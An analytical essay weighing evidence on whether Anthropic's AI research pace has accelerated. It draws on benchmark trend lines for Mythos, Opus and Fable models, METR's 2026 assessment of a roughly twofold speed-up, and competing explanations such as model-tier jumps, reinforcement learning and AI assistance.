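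Mythos Preview's score was also harder to measure than most. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model, explains that most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, and that other reasonable choices of benchmarks could have made it look stronger or weaker. Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upward but credited human research, not help from AI. According to the notes, the slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview and can't show how much the model will speed up work on its successors.

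### Claude Opus 4.7, nine days later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. To compare it with the earlier trend, Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, down from Anthropic's earlier estimate of 15.7 for the period up to Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in the comments on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the new line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. That put Opus 4.7 less than a month ahead of the old trend and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

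Mythos is a larger and more expensive tier of model than Opus, so these scores are not an outlier and a return to the trend within a single series. A company that introduces a larger tier can get a one-time gain from its size while its smaller models continue along their old trend line. Opus 4.7's score fits that explanation well, but it doesn't show whether the next Mythos model would fall back toward the line.

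Opus 4.7's score is evidence against an early speed-up across all of Anthropic's models. If the pace of the Opus models had doubled when Opus 4.5 came out in November, Opus 4.7 should have scored about 5 points above the old line, or slightly less because the line includes Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It scored only 1.0 point above. But if the pace had doubled only on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, the expected gap would have been just 1.9 points, which is too close to the observed gap to rule out this later speed-up.

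One commenter on the post took Opus 4.7's ordinary score as confirmation that Mythos had not sped up the Opus models. But the commenter added that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 partly on the outputs of the larger Mythos Preview, a technique called *distillation*. In that case, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the Opus trend without Mythos.

Epoch's public scores from September 2026 show the same split between tiers. Claude Fable 5, released in June, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so it belongs to the larger tier.

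| From | To | Days | Rise in ECI | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 522 | 19.9 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 185 | 7.8 | 15.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 197 | 12.6 | 23.3 |

Anthropic's pace barely changed after November 2025 if we follow only Opus, but it rose by a factor of 1.7 if we extend the period by 12 days to end with Fable 5. Until June, a single step up to the larger tier could explain nearly all of the apparent acceleration in Anthropic's public models.

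### Estimates that put Mythos on the public trend

Epoch had not published a score for Mythos Preview when people began arguing about it, so outsiders made their own estimates. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that these estimates put the model on the public ECI's trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, however, the model seemed to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

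A commenter objected that the outside estimates were not independent evidence, because they started from the AECI scores that Anthropic had published. The estimates converted those scores to the public scale without testing the model again, and the conversion depends on the weak link between the two sets of benchmarks.

Both findings can still be right, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, not with the best models from any company. On Epoch's September scores, Opus 4.6 was about two points below the public trend line at release, so part of a jump from there would have been catching up to the trend.

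### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Much better evidence came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had seen scores for models Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

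Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow future research. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

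METR also relied on Anthropic's scores and records because it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. That is sensible if METR dated every model this way. If it dated public models by their release instead, a typical delay of six weeks between internal access and release would make the unreleased models look about 1.8 points further ahead at the old rate.

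METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate depended heavily on how METR did the analysis.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

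The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because the newest models have nearly solved many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes their scores less precise. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the capabilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

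Bot Mutiny offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the industry's earlier progress look too fast. If the second explanation is right, 1.9 is the more reliable figure for Anthropic. Either way, 1.4 is closer to what the public frontier would show.

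In reporting the result, AP (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's judgement was narrower and covered only well-specified tasks, where a computer or person can easily check the answer. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with it.

The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company promised to treat progress as dramatically accelerated if the pace reached twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI was plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report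 that one indicator implied 1.97. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the July models had passed the early warning threshold. The AECI's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### What the unreleased models added

A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration would lead to very different scores, but only after some time has passed. Assuming Mythos Preview did raise Anthropic's level in April, the table shows how much higher later models should score if progress then returned to 15.5 AECI points a year, and if it continued at 28.8.

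| Time after Mythos Preview | Rise at the old rate | Rise at the faster rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 5.2 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| 6 months | 7.8 | 14.4 | 6.7 |

At two months, the difference is about as large as the error on one score. By October, the difference should have been much easier to see, and METR had scores for Anthropic's newest internal models.

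In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, writes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have claimed that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models scored too far above the old trend for that explanation to work. According to Mowshowitz, including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 in a Claude Haiku system card to about 1.9. Brinsa likewise reports that newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

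The ratio rose only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9, but the new models were more informative than that change suggests. A jump in the middle of a period can produce the same average slope as steady acceleration, and the public models did not extend far enough past April to distinguish the two.

Because METR dated these models by internal use, a longer release delay in 2026 could not have hidden an acceleration. But there were only a few new data points. The LessWrong commenter dprkay noticed that two of the numbered models on METR's chart share dates with public models, and infers that each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. The versions differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. If dprkay is right, these pairs add little independent evidence, because anything unusual about the pretrained model would affect both versions.

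### A jump together with a faster trend

METR's evidence counts against a jump with no later acceleration. It doesn't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, the account dprkay prefers.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways. In one version, dprkay left out the cheaper Sonnet models and allowed the line to jump when Mythos arrived. The data then fitted quite well with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview raised the figure to 1.69.

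Including a jump lowers the estimated slope because the jump accounts for some of the rise. The new line then only has to follow the later models, rather than also climb from the level of the earlier models to Mythos Preview and everything after it.

dprkay added the ten weeks because a model should take time to affect research. Researchers have to learn how to use it, and the next model then needs training. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to show up. If AI assistance caused the acceleration, a break in late 2025 would therefore point to Opus 4.5 or an earlier model, since Mythos did not exist yet.

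It will be hard to tell the two accounts apart using benchmark scores. If the earlier pace was 15.5 points a year, dprkay's factor of 1.63 implies about 25 points a year and METR's factor of 1.9 implies about 29. After six months, the predictions would differ by only about two points.

dprkay also fitted a line with the Mythos models left out. The recent Opus slope came to 34.8 points a year, even steeper than the slope with Mythos included. This looks very different from the calm Opus record up to May. The likeliest explanation is that Opus was catching up, perhaps because Anthropic could now train it on outputs from Mythos. dprkay points out that such a rate can't last for long, or Opus would soon overtake the larger models.

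Size might explain the jump at Mythos, but METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. dprkay suggests that both could be true if Mythos Preview used as much computing power as the long-term trend would predict, while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 used much less. Switching to Mythos would then raise the score suddenly even if Anthropic's largest training runs were growing no faster than before. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, but this doesn't settle the question because the Mythos tier may be an exception.

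dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the pace only recently. The post also allows that the whole pattern could be noise, because the error bars are large and people expected to find an acceleration.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up with 2024

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist accepts the change in slope but disputes what it means. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, includes a response to METR's report that separates the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's models account for most of the doubling in the public frontier's pace in 2024. Anthropic's trend shows no such speed-up that year. It sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, and was roughly straight before and after.

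On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. The frontier did not move about four times as fast as it did before 2024, as it would have if a second acceleration had come on top of the first. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

The argument depends on what happens to the frontier when a new company takes the lead. Suppose company A is at 160 points and gains 14 a year. Company B is at 153, and its pace has just doubled to 28 a year. For the next six months, the frontier rises at A's 14 points a year and doesn't reflect B's acceleration. Then B overtakes A, and the frontier starts rising at 28 points a year. A chart of the frontier therefore shows a break six months after B sped up, when neither company is changing its pace.

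Something similar could have happened in 2024 and 2026. OpenAI set most of the records after releasing its first reasoning models, so the frontier's trend was largely OpenAI's trend. As Anthropic catches up, the frontier's trend is increasingly Anthropic's. Someone who fits one curve to both periods may see continuous acceleration where two companies each sped up once.

The public scores support the part about timing. Anthropic's trend was 13.9 points a year up to Opus 4.5, including the whole period in which OpenAI's reasoning models were raising the frontier. But Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, nine months before Opus 4.5. So nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the speed-up came from the scale of reinforcement learning rather than its introduction.

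EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR listed Anthropic's slow earlier growth among the reasons its estimate might be too high. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is what you would expect if part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with other developers.

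METR disagrees about what has sustained the pace since then. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that might support the figure. If reinforcement learning started the faster trend and AI assistance later sustained it, the effect of AI assistance must have grown as that of reinforcement learning faded. The published scores can't show whether that happened, because either one cause or two could produce the same steady slope.

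### Tests of the rival causes

Later data could distinguish between the two causes if they would have different effects. A late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning should make Anthropic's models improve at a faster but steady rate, as it seems to have done for OpenAI's.

AI assistance should be less steady. Cotra argues that doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers improve only the methods, while capability also depends on computing power, so methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter about equally in finding those improvements, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Researchers would also use up the easier ideas sooner, so AI would have to help more and more to keep progress at twice the old rate.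 If its help grew faster than that, the trend would steepen again.

Another test uses *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has now published the company's loss curve. If reinforcement learning alone caused Anthropic's acceleration, the loss curve should have no break matching the one in the AECI. If research of every kind got faster, both should bend.

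OpenAI's curve does have a break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had tested on text from its own code. The paper's measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that ordinary causes could explain this. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at the same time. The release of such a backlog would be a level shift. It could look like a slope change for several months if OpenAI applied the improvements over several larger training runs.

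Loss also seems to be a poor guide to how much scores on the capability index change. From GPT-5.4 Pro in March to GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's ECI score rose by about 7.5 points, or 15 a year. That is almost exactly the old trend, even though the company's loss was falling seven times as fast as before. A break in Anthropic's loss curve would therefore be evidence that something changed in pretraining, but it would not establish that overall capability had accelerated by the same factor.

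Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI output by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. This is a reasonable challenge to METR's explanation, though it is little help in judging whether Anthropic's slope changed. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might also choose better experiments instead of running more.

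In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. Brinsa explains that an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

A faster AECI trend may also not mean faster improvement at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on ECI scores gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that this gap has been widening, so the index may overstate how fast models are improving at work that has no clear answer.

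Forecasters still reacted strongly to METR's main estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined a doubled pace with the 80% share and concluded that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before. They moved their forecasts for AI that can replace the best human researchers to 2027. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 and the same share, they would have gotten only about 1.3.

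### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report. The model set a record of 174 on the public ECI, and Epoch judged it above the earlier trend. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Comparing Fable 5.2's score with Epoch's September trend line overstates how far the model was above the trend, because Epoch had recalculated its scores in the meantime. The line was at 165.3 points for early September, and extending it by 67 days at 14 points a year gives 167.9, about 6 points below Fable 5.2's score. But the recalculation had raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169 without any change to the model.

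The newer edition also spreads the models further apart. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over it grew from 16 points to 19, and GPT-4 fell from 126 to 122. If the whole upper part of the scale stretched as much as Astra's lead, the old pace of 14 points a year would now be about 16.6.

| Method | Expected score | Excess for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| September trend line, unadjusted | 167.9 | 6.1 |
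| September trend line, raised by 3 points | 170.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra's new score plus 14 points a year | 171.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra's new score plus 16.6 points a year | 172.0 | 2.0 |

The three adjusted estimates put Fable 5.2 two to three points above trend, or roughly two months ahead. Recent ECI scores have 90% ranges of about three points in each direction, so measurement error could explain a gap this size in one model.

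Two models from different companies scored at about the same level, which makes it less likely that the result was luck. Luck is still possible, because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and their scores could share some of the same errors. The time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 accounts for only about half of Fable 5.2's 5-point lead.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 both belong to the larger tier, so comparing them removes the effect of moving up to it. Fable 5's September score of 162.5 would be about 165 on the newer scale. The rise to Fable 5.2's 174 took 153 days, a pace of about 21 points a year, or 1.3 to 1.5 times the old trend. That gain is larger than a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate would have produced, but smaller than a full doubling of the old rate would have.

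This result is closest to METR's 1.4 for all developers and to dprkay's combination of a jump and a moderate acceleration. But it is weak evidence, because errors in the two scores could move the yearly rate by about 10 points in either direction, a range that includes both no acceleration and a doubling.

GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence against the idea that only Anthropic is now speeding up. OpenAI gained about 5 points in at most eleven weeks, a pace of roughly 24 points a year. If OpenAI had stayed on its post-2024 trend, Anthropic should have begun to pull away. The gain could be a one-time effect of OpenAI's recovery from its pretraining problems, or a lasting one if AI assistance is speeding up work at both companies.

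The next few record scores should help distinguish between these explanations. The frontier will reach about 181 by May 2027 if it returns to gaining 14 points a year, or about 188 if its pace has doubled. That seven-point difference would be larger than the usual error on a single score, as long as Epoch measures the new models and Fable 5.2 in the same edition of the index.
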